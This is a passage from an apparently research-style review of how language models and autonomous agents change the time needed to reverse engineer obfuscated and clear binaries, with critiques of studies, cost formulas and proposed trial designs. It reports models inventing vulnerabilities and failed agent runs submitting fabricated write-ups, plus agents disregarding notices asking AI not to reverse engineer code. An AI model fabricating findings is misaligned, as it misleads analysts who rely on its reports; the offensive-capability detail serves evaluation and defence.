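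A paired test might have detected a smaller effect. Every expert worked both with and without the model, but the researchers compared the two sets of sessions as if they came from different people. Comparing each expert's two sessions would have removed much of the variation due to skill. If people's rates on the two programs had a correlation of 0.5, a paired test could reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

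The study also doesn't establish that novices gained more than experts. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other can arise even when the true gains are the same. The researchers would have to test whether the novices' gain was larger than the experts', and they report no such test. Novices probably did benefit more, given the results of Yakdan's group, but how much more is unknown.

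Of the 48 participants, 44 agreed that the model let them understand functions faster, so at least 20 of the 24 experts did. The experts may have been right about individual functions even if their overall rate hardly changed.

A summary published by EURECOM, the French research institute where one of the researchers works, compares the experts' result with a trial by the AI evaluator METR. Experienced open-source developers in that trial were 19% slower when they could use AI tools. The comparison is loose because Basque's experts showed no reliable change in either direction.

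### Faster on standard algorithms, slower on custom code

With the model, experts spent significantly less time on four functions that implemented standard algorithms (TEA, Base64 decoding, heapsort and a simple form of compression). They spent significantly more time on two functions that the researchers had written specially for the programs. They kept returning to one of these, which handled requests to the server.

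The paper describes the savings as "up to 2.4×" faster, a 238% decrease in analysis time, and "at least 248% faster". A 238% decrease is impossible because time cannot fall by more than 100%. All three figures probably refer to roughly the same ratio, which is that an expert takes about 2.4 times as long without the model. That saves about 58% of the time, so a five-minute function would take just over two minutes. If "248% faster" instead meant a 248% increase in speed, the saving would be 71%.

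The slowdown figure is also ambiguous. Experts with the model were at least "314% slower" on the two custom functions, which could mean they took at least 3.1 or 4.1 times as long. At those rates, a function that takes five minutes without the model would take about 16 or 21 minutes.

Basque and colleagues suggest that experts let the model handle routine code and spent their effort on the unusual parts, which would explain why their overall rate barely changed. But the model's answers about custom code may also have confused them or given them more claims to check. The times alone don't show which explanation is right.

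An earlier report on the same project, SoS-VO's *Research Team Status* for the last three months of 2024, had different findings, based on preliminary results from 39 participants. People with the model saved about 60 seconds per function on average. Only four of 51 functions showed a significant difference in time, and in three cases the model more than doubled the time. The savings were not concentrated in standard algorithms.

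The final result about experts covers only some of the participants, so it doesn't directly contradict the interim one. But the change suggests that results for individual functions depend heavily on who is in the sample. Even so, the four faster functions are unlikely to all be standard algorithms by chance. Only 13 of the 50 functions whose names the researchers compared were standard algorithms, so four functions drawn at random would all be standard algorithms about three times in a thousand.

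The model was also better at naming functions that implement standard algorithms, with 85% of its names correct compared with 66% for people. The paper calls this difference significant but gives a p-value of 0.4, perhaps a typo for 0.04. On the other functions, the model was right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that was not significant.

### Why more names did not mean more understanding

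With the model, the average number of names, types and comments in the code rose from 54 to 84 for experts (56%) and from 41 to 67 for novices (63%). The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, an increase of at least 66%.

People who created more names and comments by hand tended to understand the programs better, but the number that the model inserted had no significant relationship with understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name is a way of understanding code, because the analyst has to decide what a function does. The analyst can skip that decision when the model supplies the name.

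Another explanation is that analysts can name more functions when they already understand more of them. The study can't separate these explanations because participants chose how many names to create. An experiment could separate them by giving everybody the same model summary and asking only half of the participants to write their own name for each function.

Participants who more often asked the model for a summary and then renamed the function themselves had higher understanding rates. The analyst still has to judge whether a summary fits the code, much as the successful participants in Yang's study checked a variable's name against how the code used it.

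### Invented vulnerabilities

The model did the most visible harm when participants asked it to find vulnerabilities. Three of them reported a buffer overflow it had suggested, a flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data. The server had no such flaw. All three spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions concerned, and according to Basque and colleagues they submitted incorrect solutions early.

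In their talk, the researchers put the rate of such inventions at three in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. That is a poor estimate of the risk of asking for vulnerabilities, because participants used that feature only 34 times, which makes the rate about 9%. Even this may be too low, because the researchers counted only inventions that reached the final write-ups. One expert mentioned another false alarm, a memory error that the model reported and the expert rejected.

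EURECOM's summary, by contrast, overstates the model's harm. It says the model's suggestions led participants to pursue false ideas in about 20% of sessions. In the paper, 20 of the 96 write-ups contained at least one misunderstanding, but ten of those came from people working without the model. The model therefore did not visibly increase the number of write-ups with misunderstandings, though only people with the model described flaws that did not exist.

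Participants who used the vulnerability search more scored lower overall. Some may have turned to it because they were already stuck, so this correlation doesn't prove that the feature lowered their scores. The three invented overflows are better evidence of harm, because the researchers could trace each one to the model's answer.

### When analysts asked for help

The ten most successful users of the model asked it 29 questions on average and the ten least successful asked 37, a difference that was not significant. The top ten averaged 1.7 questions per function, half the bottom ten's 3.4. They also asked fewer questions about large functions, and nine of them typically asked all their questions about a function the first time they opened it.

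Basque and colleagues conclude that a model helps most when an analyst first sees a function, and that repeated questions bring less and less benefit. Asking early makes sense for standard algorithms, which the model either recognises at once or doesn't. But people also ask more questions when a function is difficult. An analyst who understands a function immediately will have a high rate and few questions, whether or not asking early helped. Researchers would need to tell some participants when to ask before recommending one strategy over another.

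Previous experience with language models made no measurable difference to performance. People who often used them for reverse engineering asked fewer questions, 20 per program compared with 35, but did not understand the programs any better.

### The limits of the models and the test

Basque and colleagues ran the experiment in 2024 and 2025. Participants could choose among five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with GPT-4o as the default, and all five are now several generations old. In Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration* (2026), a member of the research group describes a hacking contest at which AI agents operated the decompiler while people supervised them. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares agents with human analysts directly. The finding that experts gained little therefore can't be used to judge how much current models can help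 them.

Participants could read the programs but not run them, and they had no debugger. This ruled out the dynamic methods that most of Votipka's experts used to test their ideas. It probably also made the model's mistakes more harmful, because participants couldn't check a suspected buffer overflow by sending the program a very long input and seeing whether it crashed. But a debugger would also have helped people without the model, so the restriction could have made the model's benefit look either larger or smaller.

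Neither program contained obfuscation. The model was most useful for recognising standard algorithms, and control-flow flattening or a custom virtual machine would hide the patterns that identify them. The survey's respondents had already noticed that models handled obfuscated code poorly. But a model that could undo an obfuscation might save far more time than one that explains clear code. Measuring the effect of AI help on protected programs therefore requires an experiment that tests people with and without AI on both clear and obfuscated versions.

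The researchers have published the two programs, the add-on and the online platform so that others can repeat the experiment with newer models. To protect participants' privacy, they do not release individual results, even on request. As a result, nobody outside the team can run a paired test on the experts' sessions or check whether the model improved novices' scores or shortened their work.

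## AI agents on tasks with known human times

In Basque's experiment, people decided what to ask the language model and what to do with its answers. An AI agent is a language model that makes those decisions itself. It calls a tool such as a decompiler, reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it submits an answer. Tests that give different agents the same reverse engineering tasks are recent. In *SoK*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 44 papers and 18 open-source projects on language models in reverse engineering and found no common benchmarks, which made systems hard to compare.

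### The same two programs, without a person at the controls

*Humans vs. Machines*, from October 2026, reports how nine models did on the two unobfuscated programs from Basque's experiment, the command server and the encrypted file store. Each model attempted each program five times. The models used IDA Pro through 61 tools and, like the human participants, could not run the programs. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the write-ups for the same seven facts that Basque's graders looked for. Three people checked 200 of its judgements, and 94.5% matched their consensus.

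For comparison, the researchers took the ten people with the highest understanding rates on each program.

| Average score out of 7 | Server | File store |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 matched the top people, meaning that the data rule out a shortfall of more than one point. On the server, the three models averaged 10.5 minutes and the top people averaged 75, which is 7.2 times as long. On the file store, the models averaged 11.1 minutes and the top people 46.6, which is 4.2 times as long.

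Those ratios cover only the three agents that did well. Failed runs can also be fast. Of the 17 runs that scored zero, 12 ended after at most two useful tool calls, and the agent still submitted a full write-up with invented claims.

The paper is also unclear about whether the top ten participants used AI. It describes them as unassisted, but its ranking covers all 48 participants on each program, half of whom had a language model for that program. If some of the top ten used one, the ratios partly compare agents with people who were also using AI.

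Choosing the people with the most understanding per minute raised the score that agents had to match, but it didn't shorten the human times much. The top tens averaged about 61 minutes across the two programs, compared with 67 for all experts and 70 for all novices. The programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen them.

The agents moved through the code very differently from people. On the server, 82% of a typical strong agent's moves went to a function with no direct link to the last one, compared with 7% for a typical top person. Only 8% of the agent's function views were repeat visits, compared with 86% for the person. The novices in *RE-Mind* spent much of their time rereading, so rereading less may explain part of the agents' speed.

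An agent has to reread code when what it has fetched no longer fits in its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. In a sample of 1,000 Windows application files, about 39% were too large for a window of a million tokens (words or parts of words), even after decompilation.

### Where human times come from

The human times for those two programs come from measured sessions. Evaluations of AI on security tasks also use expert estimates, people's recollections and first-solve times from hacking contests.

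Measured sessions are the most reliable of these, but they are expensive, so the tasks are short and the participants few. Their averages are also too low when a time limit cuts off the slowest people. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how quickly measured times become scarce as tasks get longer. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its security suite, which includes reverse engineering, and used expert estimates for the rest.

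AISI uses these times to calculate a time horizon, the length of task, measured in expert time, that a model completes with a given probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. By spring 2026 the suite was nearly too easy to measure the best models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. But AISI has only a few measured times for those six tasks, so the human data behind these results is the weakest in the suite. The suite also tests other skills, such as attacking websites, and the published horizons don't separate them from reverse engineering.

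A study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, involved ten professional security experts. In the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Ten experts is a small sample for estimating human times, given how widely experts' times varied in *RE-Mind*.

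First-solve times are easy to collect because contest websites record when a team first solves each puzzle. They measure the fastest team's time, not a typical analyst's. If five analysts need one, two, three, four and five hours, the first-solve time is one hour and the typical time is three. The fastest time usually falls further as more teams enter.

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used such times as the main reference for its other contest estimates. Peters later agreed that this could be a significant reason why his time horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software engineering, since a human time that is too short makes a model's success look less impressive than it is.

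Teamwork also makes first-solve times harder to interpret. Four people who solve a puzzle together in two hours have put in up to eight hours of labour. But a team may work on other puzzles first, and then the recorded time includes time spent on those.

Experts can estimate times for tasks that would take too long to time directly, but their estimates can be too low or too high. Someone who already knows the solution may forget how many dead ends a newcomer would explore, while someone who has never tried the task may overestimate how long it takes. Sometimes a language model helps to make the estimate. Peters (2025) says in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* that his earlier human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and that all the data on longer tasks came from contests. *BRIDGE* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to estimate how many minutes an experienced security researcher would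 need for a contest puzzle. A model may overestimate the human time for a task that is hard for models, which would make the comparison with AI partly circular.

Recollection is the weakest source of data on how long jobs take. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) cites earlier work for the claims that a single binary can take hours or even months, and that a junior engineer may need three times as long as a senior one. The job lengths in Votipka's interviews were recollections too. People remember unusual jobs better than routine ones, and they often remember calendar time rather than hours worked, so a job that "took a month" may have involved 40 hours of work. When people report how much time AI saved on a project, they are often guessing how long the work would have taken without it, and they may want the tool to look good.

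### Larger programs, with and without protection

In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on much larger programs. Their benchmark, SRE-Bench, contains 19 programs that average about 16,900 lines. Reverse engineering experts wrote them from scratch so that no model could have seen them in training. The programs include games, harmless imitations of malware, and file compressors for which the agent has to write a decompressor. The researchers compiled them into 262 binaries, 128 of them with added protection, and set six tasks for each binary.

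The protections encrypt the program and decrypt it piece by piece as it runs. They also use anti-debugging techniques and a custom virtual machine that controls the decryption. In the public version of the test, models kept their normal safeguards and had at most 500 steps and six hours per binary.

| Model | Score out of 6, unprotected | Score out of 6, protected | Cost per point, protected relative to unprotected |
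|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.83 | 5.73 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 | 3.4 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.32 | 15 times |

The scores compare binaries compiled the same way, while the costs cover a wider range of builds. The other five models scored 0.33 or less on protected binaries.

On the binaries where it produced a result, GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks 82% of the time, averaging 18 minutes and $13.50 per binary. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six 31.5% of the time, averaging 88 minutes and $42.50.

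However, GPT-6 Astra's average excludes 81 of the 262 binaries, and it includes none of the model's attempts at the games. The model produced no gradable result for those 81, largely because it refused on safety grounds. In a second test without safeguards or budget limits, the games were its weakest area. It fully solved 68% of them on the first attempt, compared with 88% of all binaries.

Protection made less difference in the second test. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 89% of unprotected binaries on the first attempt and 87% of protected ones, averaged over the eight combinations of protections. Claude Opus 5.5's rate fell from 85% to 78%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 64% to 47%. The two tests used different measures, but GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller drop in the second test suggests that limits on steps and time, or the safeguards, caused part of its decline in the public test.

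GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the binaries at least once in four attempts at each. On 69 binaries, some attempts were right and others wrong, and only the researchers, using their private grader, could tell which. The published figures don't include the work an analyst would have to do to find a correct answer.

The agents took longer on larger programs even when the programs were unprotected. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 4.5 minutes and $0.90 for a compressor of about 1,100 lines, but 95 minutes and $31 for a full-sized one. The programs in *Humans vs. Machines* are smaller than either compressor, so its four- to sevenfold ratios may not apply to larger software. People would need longer on larger programs too, but Spence and colleagues give no human solving times. The more than 5,000 expert hours they report were spent creating the benchmark's programs and protections, not reverse engineering them.

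### Which protections still slow models

Missing names clearly slowed students in the Java experiments, but stripping the names from the unprotected SRE-Bench binaries had no effect on the score of the best model, GPT-6 Astra. It lowered the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 by between 10% and 15%, and those of the four weakest models by between 50% and 71%. Compiler optimisation, which makes machine code harder for people to follow, made almost no difference to the scores of the four strongest models.

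Opaque predicates and very small virtual machines also seem to be little obstacle to agents, at least in tiny programs. In a test from May 2026, *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave agents five minutes and three submissions for each of 12 generated programs with 17 to 54 lines of source code. GPT-5.5 solved 11, Claude Opus 4.7 seven and Kimi K2 five. GPT-5.5 solved all six easier programs, one of which contained a miniature virtual machine, and five of the six harder ones, one of which had opaque predicates. It solved only three of eight puzzles by hobbyists, so success on generated exercises doesn't guarantee success on programs written by other people.

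The available results for control-flow flattening in binaries are from older models. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (April 2026) asked models to rewrite decompiled code that combined flattening with fake branches and other transformations. At the heaviest obfuscation level, DeepSeek-R1 preserved about 63% of the program's meaning, according to an automatic similarity score, and ChatDEOB, a model trained for deobfuscation, preserved 58%. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and GPT-4o and o1, which the paper also tested, date from 2024, so the results are of little use for judging current models. The researchers also estimated readability from a complexity metric, which is weak evidence that the rewritten code would save an analyst time.

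Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, found that models working directly on obfuscated code often did as well as, or better than, models working on a restored version. When models first restored the code themselves, they fixed some failures but got many cases wrong that they would otherwise have got right. This hurt weaker models the most. A person might still benefit from a restored version, but would have to check that it does the same thing as the original.

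Commercial virtual machines remain hard for small models. *OASIF* (2026) tested models on code protected with three commercial tools. The models' training for the task had not included these tools' private instruction languages. Qwen2.5-Coder, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, succeeded on 44% of the tasks for Code Virtualizer, 33% for VMProtect and 9% for Themida. Extra training raised these rates to 59%, 50% and 14.5%.

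Current frontier models can handle at least some virtual machines in large programs. In SRE-Bench, an agent has to work out the logic of a small virtual machine inside a network program to complete all six of the program's tasks. GPT-6 Astra, run without safeguards, completed all six on 88% to 100% of first attempts, depending on the programming language. But these virtual machines are much more limited than those produced by commercial tools that translate whole functions. Mo's figures for human analysts, though unreliable, suggest that VMProtect and Themida cause some of the longest delays, so testing the strongest agents on them would be especially useful.

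Defenders may also start to design protections against agents instead of people. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) predicts obfuscation intended to waste an agent's processing time, since an agent can spend hours fixated on one part of a program if no person stops it. Spence and colleagues tried an early anti-agent defence by adding notices to their binaries asking AI systems not to reverse engineer them, but it failed. Capable agents quickly recognised the notices as harmless text, and in one case a notice helped an agent find the protected code.

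### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have timed people and an agent on the same obfuscated binary. *Humans vs. Machines* comes closest, with measured times for both on the same binaries, but without obfuscation. SRE-Bench compares protected and unprotected binaries, but only for agents. Le's follow-up to the Python and JavaScript experiment gave people and models the same obfuscated source code, but compared accuracy, not time.

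GPT-6 Astra's 1.5-fold increase in cost per point can't be compared with the Turin students' extra six minutes, because both the programs and the protections differed. SRE-Bench mainly tests encryption and anti-debugging, while the students worked on flattened source code.

An easy first step would be to give a current agent the three flattened programs from Turin, for which success rates and times from 152 students already exist. The agent would need the same source code, the same tests for a correct repair and the same 70-minute limit. This would not test the agent on a binary, and it would compare the agent with students rather than professionals, but the obfuscation would be the same for both.

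## Calculating an AI speed-up from human times

Suppose an agent reliably repairs the layered version of the arithmetic quiz from Turin in ten minutes. Its speed-up is the human time divided by ten minutes, but the same experiment gives at least two human times. The students who succeeded took about 47 minutes, which makes the agent 4.7 times as fast. But two thirds of the students failed. If we include their time, students spent about 191 minutes per successful repair, which makes the agent 19 times as fast.

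Percentage changes in time are also easy to confuse with speed-ups. A speed-up is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time the same task takes with AI, to the same standard of success. A task that takes 19% longer with AI has a speed-up of 1/1.19, or about 0.84. One that takes 18% less time has a speed-up of 1/0.82, or about 1.22.

### Which studies can serve as baselines

Some of the studies give a ratio, such as how much longer people take on obfuscated code, while others give an absolute time for a task that an AI system could also attempt.

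| Study | Participants | Code and tools | Task and time limit | Failures | Clear-code control | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceccato and colleagues, Java | 74 students | Decompiled Java, debugger | Answer questions and make changes, two hours per program | Left out of average times | In three of five experiments | Ratio |
| Viticchié and colleagues, merged variables | 15 students | C source, debugger | Find or control lottery numbers, 105 minutes | Left out of the sixfold figure | Yes | Rough ratio |
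| Viticchié and colleagues, code on a server | 87 students | C source | Change a game, two hours | Counted in success rates | Yes | Mainly success rates |
| Regano and colleagues | 152 students | C source, any familiar tools | Repair a bug, 70 minutes | Left out of the time analysis | Only in a warm-up | Ratio for a second layer, and absolute times |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 students | Short functions, pencil and paper | Predict outputs, 75 minutes for 12 | Included in average times | Yes | Ratio for tracing by hand |
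| Mantovani and colleagues | 72 students and contest players | Disassembly in a blurred viewer | Find the right input, sessions of up to 941 minutes | Left out | Clear code only | Absolute times |
| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices, 24 experts | Binaries in IDA Pro, no debugger | Explain an attack, no stated limit | Partial credit | Clear code only | Ratio for AI help, and times for partial understanding |
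| Ceccato and colleagues, ASPIRE | Professional testers | Protected binaries, professional tools | Defeat protections, 30 days | No attack times published | No | Neither |
| Mo and colleagues | 12 students, three professionals | Binaries with virtual machines | Reconstruct algorithms, a limit that contradicts the times | Left out of average times | Yes | Neither, until someone explains the times |

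A ratio can apply to faster or slower analysts if the protection delays them all by the same factor, but nobody has shown that it does so for students and professionals. An absolute time applies only to people of similar skill doing the same task with similar tools. None of these studies gives a reliable time for professionals working on an obfuscated binary.

Expert estimates are not a very reliable substitute for measured times. Before their experiment, Basque and colleagues estimated, with help from 13 experts and some novice volunteers, that experts could solve each program within an hour and novices within two. The experts in the experiment spent 67 minutes and earned only 4.8 of the 8 points on average, so an hour was too short for a typical full solution.

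Poor reporting of human baselines is common in AI evaluation. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of models that answer questions about images. Forty-nine gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, under what conditions, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and justify whatever they use instead. Reverse engineering studies would also need to state the form of the code, its protections and the permitted tools.

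### How failures change the delay

On the arithmetic quiz, 19 of 25 students (76%) succeeded against flattening with split blocks, and 17 of 52 (33%) succeeded against layered flattening. Successful attempts against layered flattening took only 14% longer (about 47 minutes versus 41), but this comparison leaves out the 35 students who failed against it and the six who failed against flattening with split blocks.

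Suppose every failure uses the full 70 minutes and a new analyst then starts from scratch, with the same chance of success. The expected work is:

minutes per success = average successful time + 70 × failures/successes

The time per successful repair is 41 + 70 × 6/19, or about 63 minutes, with the single technique. It is 47 + 70 × 35/17, or about 191 minutes, with both. Under these assumptions, layering the techniques triples the time per successful repair.

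The inputs are good enough for a rough answer. The students reported their own times, but Regano and colleagues checked these against the time stamps on the submitted forms and found no inconsistencies. The 41 and 47 minutes are estimates from a statistical model, not raw averages, and in the model, layering adds the same six minutes to every program. Both are for a student's first obfuscated program. Subtracting the seven and a half minutes that students saved on their second would raise the ratio slightly, to 3.3. The researchers say only that failed attempts "mostly" lasted until the end. If failures averaged 60 minutes instead of 70, the ratio would be 2.8.

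The small sample matters more, because 17 successes in 52 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 21% to 46%, which would put the layered version between roughly 130 and 300 minutes per success. The quiz is also the program on which layering had the largest effect; the same calculation gives a ratio of only about 1.5 for the number program and tic-tac-toe. Layering the quiz raises the time per success 2.3-fold compared with the other single technique, flattening that uses opaque predicates.

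The restart assumption also matters, because a real analyst who is still working after 70 minutes would usually carry on. In the earlier example of five people whose times all double, only two finish within the 70-minute limit, after 40 and 60 minutes. The average successful time rises by just 25%, which understates the doubling, while minutes per success rise almost fourfold, from 40 to (40 + 60 + 3 × 70)/2 = 155, which overstates it.

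Survival analysis, developed for medical studies in which some patients are still alive at the end, is the standard way to handle such censored times. In the example, one of five people finishes at 40 minutes, leaving 80% still working, and another finishes at 60, leaving 60%. The other three count as still working at 70 minutes, with no assumption about when they would have finished. Fewer than half have finished, so we know only that the median time is more than 70 minutes.

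To estimate times beyond the limit, researchers have to assume how completion times are distributed. If the chance of finishing in the next minute never changes, the estimated average time equals the minutes per success, which is 191 for the layered quiz. A lognormal distribution is often more realistic because it allows for many moderate times and a few very long ones. A rough lognormal fit to the two success rates and the 41-minute average gives median times of about 48 minutes for the single technique and 89 minutes for both techniques together, a ratio of 1.8. It predicts that successful students would average 51 minutes on the layered version, slightly more than the reported 47, so the fit is plausible but not exact.

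| Arithmetic quiz | Single technique | Layered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of successful attempts | 41 minutes | 47 minutes | 1.14 |
| Average of all attempts, counting failures as 70 minutes | 48 minutes | 63 minutes | 1.3 |
| Median if everyone could carry on, from the lognormal fit | 48 minutes | 89 minutes | 1.8 |
| Minutes per success, with a new analyst after each failure | 63 minutes | 191 minutes | 3.0 |

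The last figure suits a contest or a company that reassigns unfinished work. It also suits agents, which often have a fixed budget per run and restart with no memory of the failed attempt. For one persistent analyst, the lognormal estimate is better, and an analysis of the published individual times would be better still.

Survival analysis can also mislead if people stop because they cannot do the task. Regano's group suspects that some of the students who failed were unable to approach the task at all. Such people might never finish, and treating them as merely slow would underestimate how strong the protection is. Researchers should record whether each attempt ended because the participant gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time.

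### How AI help changes potency

De Sutter and colleagues point out that there is no generally agreed method for quantifying potency. If we measure it in time instead of lines of code, it becomes:

potency = time on obfuscated code / time on clear code − 1

A potency of 5 means that the obfuscated version takes six times as long. AI help changes both times, so it can raise or lower the potency even though the protection itself stays the same. Dividing the ratio of times with AI by the ratio without AI gives:

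(1 + potency with AI) / (1 + potency without AI) = speed-up on clear code / speed-up on obfuscated code

This follows from rearranging the four times and requires no assumption about how the AI works. But all four times must be for the same task and treat failures the same way. Combining people's times on successful attempts with an agent's minutes per success would produce a meaningless potency.

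Here is an invented example in which a job takes two hours with clear code and 12 with obfuscated code.

| Situation | Clear code | Obfuscated code | Potency | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 hours | 12 hours | 5 | 10 hours |
| AI makes both four times faster | 0.5 hours | 3 hours | 5 | 2.5 hours |
| AI makes clear code four times faster and obfuscated code twice as fast | 0.5 hours | 6 hours | 11 | 5.5 hours |
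| AI makes clear code four times faster and obfuscated code 12 times faster | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 1 | 0.5 hours |

If AI makes work on both versions four times faster, potency stays at 5 but the defender loses three quarters of the delay. For a defender who needs to hold attackers off until the next release, the hours of delay matter more than the potency ratio.

In the third case, potency more than doubles because the AI helps less with the obfuscated code, but the attacker still finishes in six hours instead of 12. To preserve the full ten-hour delay, the obfuscated job would have to take 10.5 hours with AI, a speed-up of only 1.14 times.

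In the last case, the AI is best at undoing the protection. A test on clear code alone would show a fourfold speed-up and miss most of the benefit.

### An experiment with and without both

Measuring these four times requires an experiment in which people work on clear and obfuscated code, with and without AI. None of the studies in the table varied both obfuscation and AI assistance. The experiment should also include two skill levels, such as trained students and working professionals, because obfuscation or AI may affect the two groups differently.

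Each participant could work on four binaries, one in each condition. The researchers would rotate the binaries so that each appears equally often in every condition, and vary the order because people improve with practice. They would use an automatic test, like the one for the repaired Turin programs, to check whether each attempt succeeded. The time limit would have to be long enough for most people to finish in the slowest condition, probably a working day.

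*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 recommendations for trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Several apply directly here:

- Measure skill before assigning people to conditions. A timed task on a clear binary without AI would be better than relying on years of experience.
- Specify what the control group may use. Here, people without AI should still have a current decompiler, a debugger and ordinary deobfuscation tools.
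- Give both groups the same interface, with the AI features disabled for the control group.
- Keep the same model version throughout, and log whether people in the control group use AI anyway.
- Apply the same scoring rules to everyone, and have graders mark written answers without knowing who had AI.

The guidelines combine established practice from other fields, but nobody has yet tested whether following this particular set improves AI trials.

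They also warn that testing an interaction takes about four times as many people as testing a main effect. Here, an interaction means that AI help changes the potency of the obfuscation. To find the average effect of AI, researchers compare the half of the sessions with AI to the half without it. To find the interaction, they calculate the effect of AI separately for clear and obfuscated code and subtract one from the other. Each of those effects comes from only half the data, and the difference between them includes the uncertainty of both.

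Suppose about two thirds of people finish a given task within a factor of 1.8 of the typical time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference between the two speed-ups at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 94 sessions at each skill level, or 24 people doing four sessions each. Slightly fewer might be enough, because comparing people with themselves removes some of the variation. Detecting a 1.5-fold difference would take about 275 sessions. For the twofold difference, using the stricter 0.5% significance level that the guidelines recommend for new claims would take about 160 sessions instead of 94. Testing whether this difference between speed-ups varies between students and professionals would take about twice as many people at each level.

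These numbers are manageable with student participants but expensive with professionals. At $100 an hour, 24 professionals working four eight-hour days would cost about $77,000 in wages.

Researchers should also give the same binaries to the AI alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how much AI increases people's ability to do harm, recommends publishing results for people alone, AI alone and people with AI, along with ratios and confidence intervals. If the agent does as well alone as with an analyst, the analyst may only be slowing it down. If the pair does much better, the agent's solo results underestimate what an attacker could achieve with it.

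Recruiting participants may be harder than doing the statistics. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated its earlier trial of experienced software developers and found that more of them declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed withheld some tasks for the same reason. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures are probably a lower bound on the benefit, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were the most likely to be missing.

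Assigning fixed tasks, one of the remedies METR proposes, would stop people from choosing the jobs they submit. It suits reverse engineering, where researchers need known programs anyway. But it wouldn't stop analysts who rely on AI from declining to join the study, so researchers should record who refuses and why.

### Checking, waiting and computing costs

An AI answer saves time only if the analyst can trust it or check it quickly. The expected time with AI is roughly:

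time to ask and check + chance of a wrong answer × (time to do the work by hand + time lost to the wrong answer)

Suppose a function takes 30 minutes to analyse by hand. Asking the AI and checking its answer takes six minutes, and one answer in five is wrong. Each wrong answer adds 40 minutes, ten lost to the error and 30 to do the analysis by hand. The expected time is 6 + 0.2 × 40 = 14 minutes, a speed-up of just over two. If obfuscation raises the time for asking and checking to 20 minutes and makes half the answers wrong, but the analysis by hand still takes 30 minutes, the expected time with the AI is 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 minutes, so working by hand would be faster.

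This calculation assumes that checking always catches the mistake. In the experiment by Basque and colleagues, one novice thought that mistakes were easy to reverse and would at worst cancel out the time saved. The three participants who believed an invented buffer overflow was real did worse, because they lost time and submitted a wrong solution. A trial that stops timing when the AI produces an answer would measure neither the lost time nor the wrong solutions.

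Time is also harder to define when an agent works alone. If it runs for 88 minutes while the analyst works on something else, the elapsed time is 88 minutes but the labour is perhaps ten. Some developers in METR's later trial had trouble reporting their time for this reason. A study should log both measures, because a defender waiting for the next release cares about elapsed time and an employer cares about labour. It should also separate active work from waiting.

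To compare costs, we have to add the price of computing to wages. Suppose an analyst earning $100 an hour needs 12 hours without AI, or three hours with AI and $50 of computing. Labour falls fourfold, but the total cost falls only 3.4-fold, from $1,200 to $350.

For an agent with a limited success rate, failed runs have to count as well:

cost per success = (computing cost + cost of checking) / chance of success

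In the tests by Spence and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $42.50 per binary and completed all six tasks 31.5% of the time, which works out to about $135 of computing per complete success. If an analyst also spends an hour at $100 checking every run, the cost rises to about $450. GPT-6 Astra cost $13.50 per binary and completed all six tasks 82% of the time on the binaries where it produced a result. With the same checking, each complete success would cost about $140, most of it wages. The hour of checking is hypothetical, and the formula assumes that each new run has the same chance of success. An agent may fail repeatedly on the same difficult binary, which would make that binary much more expensive.

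### Baselines that age

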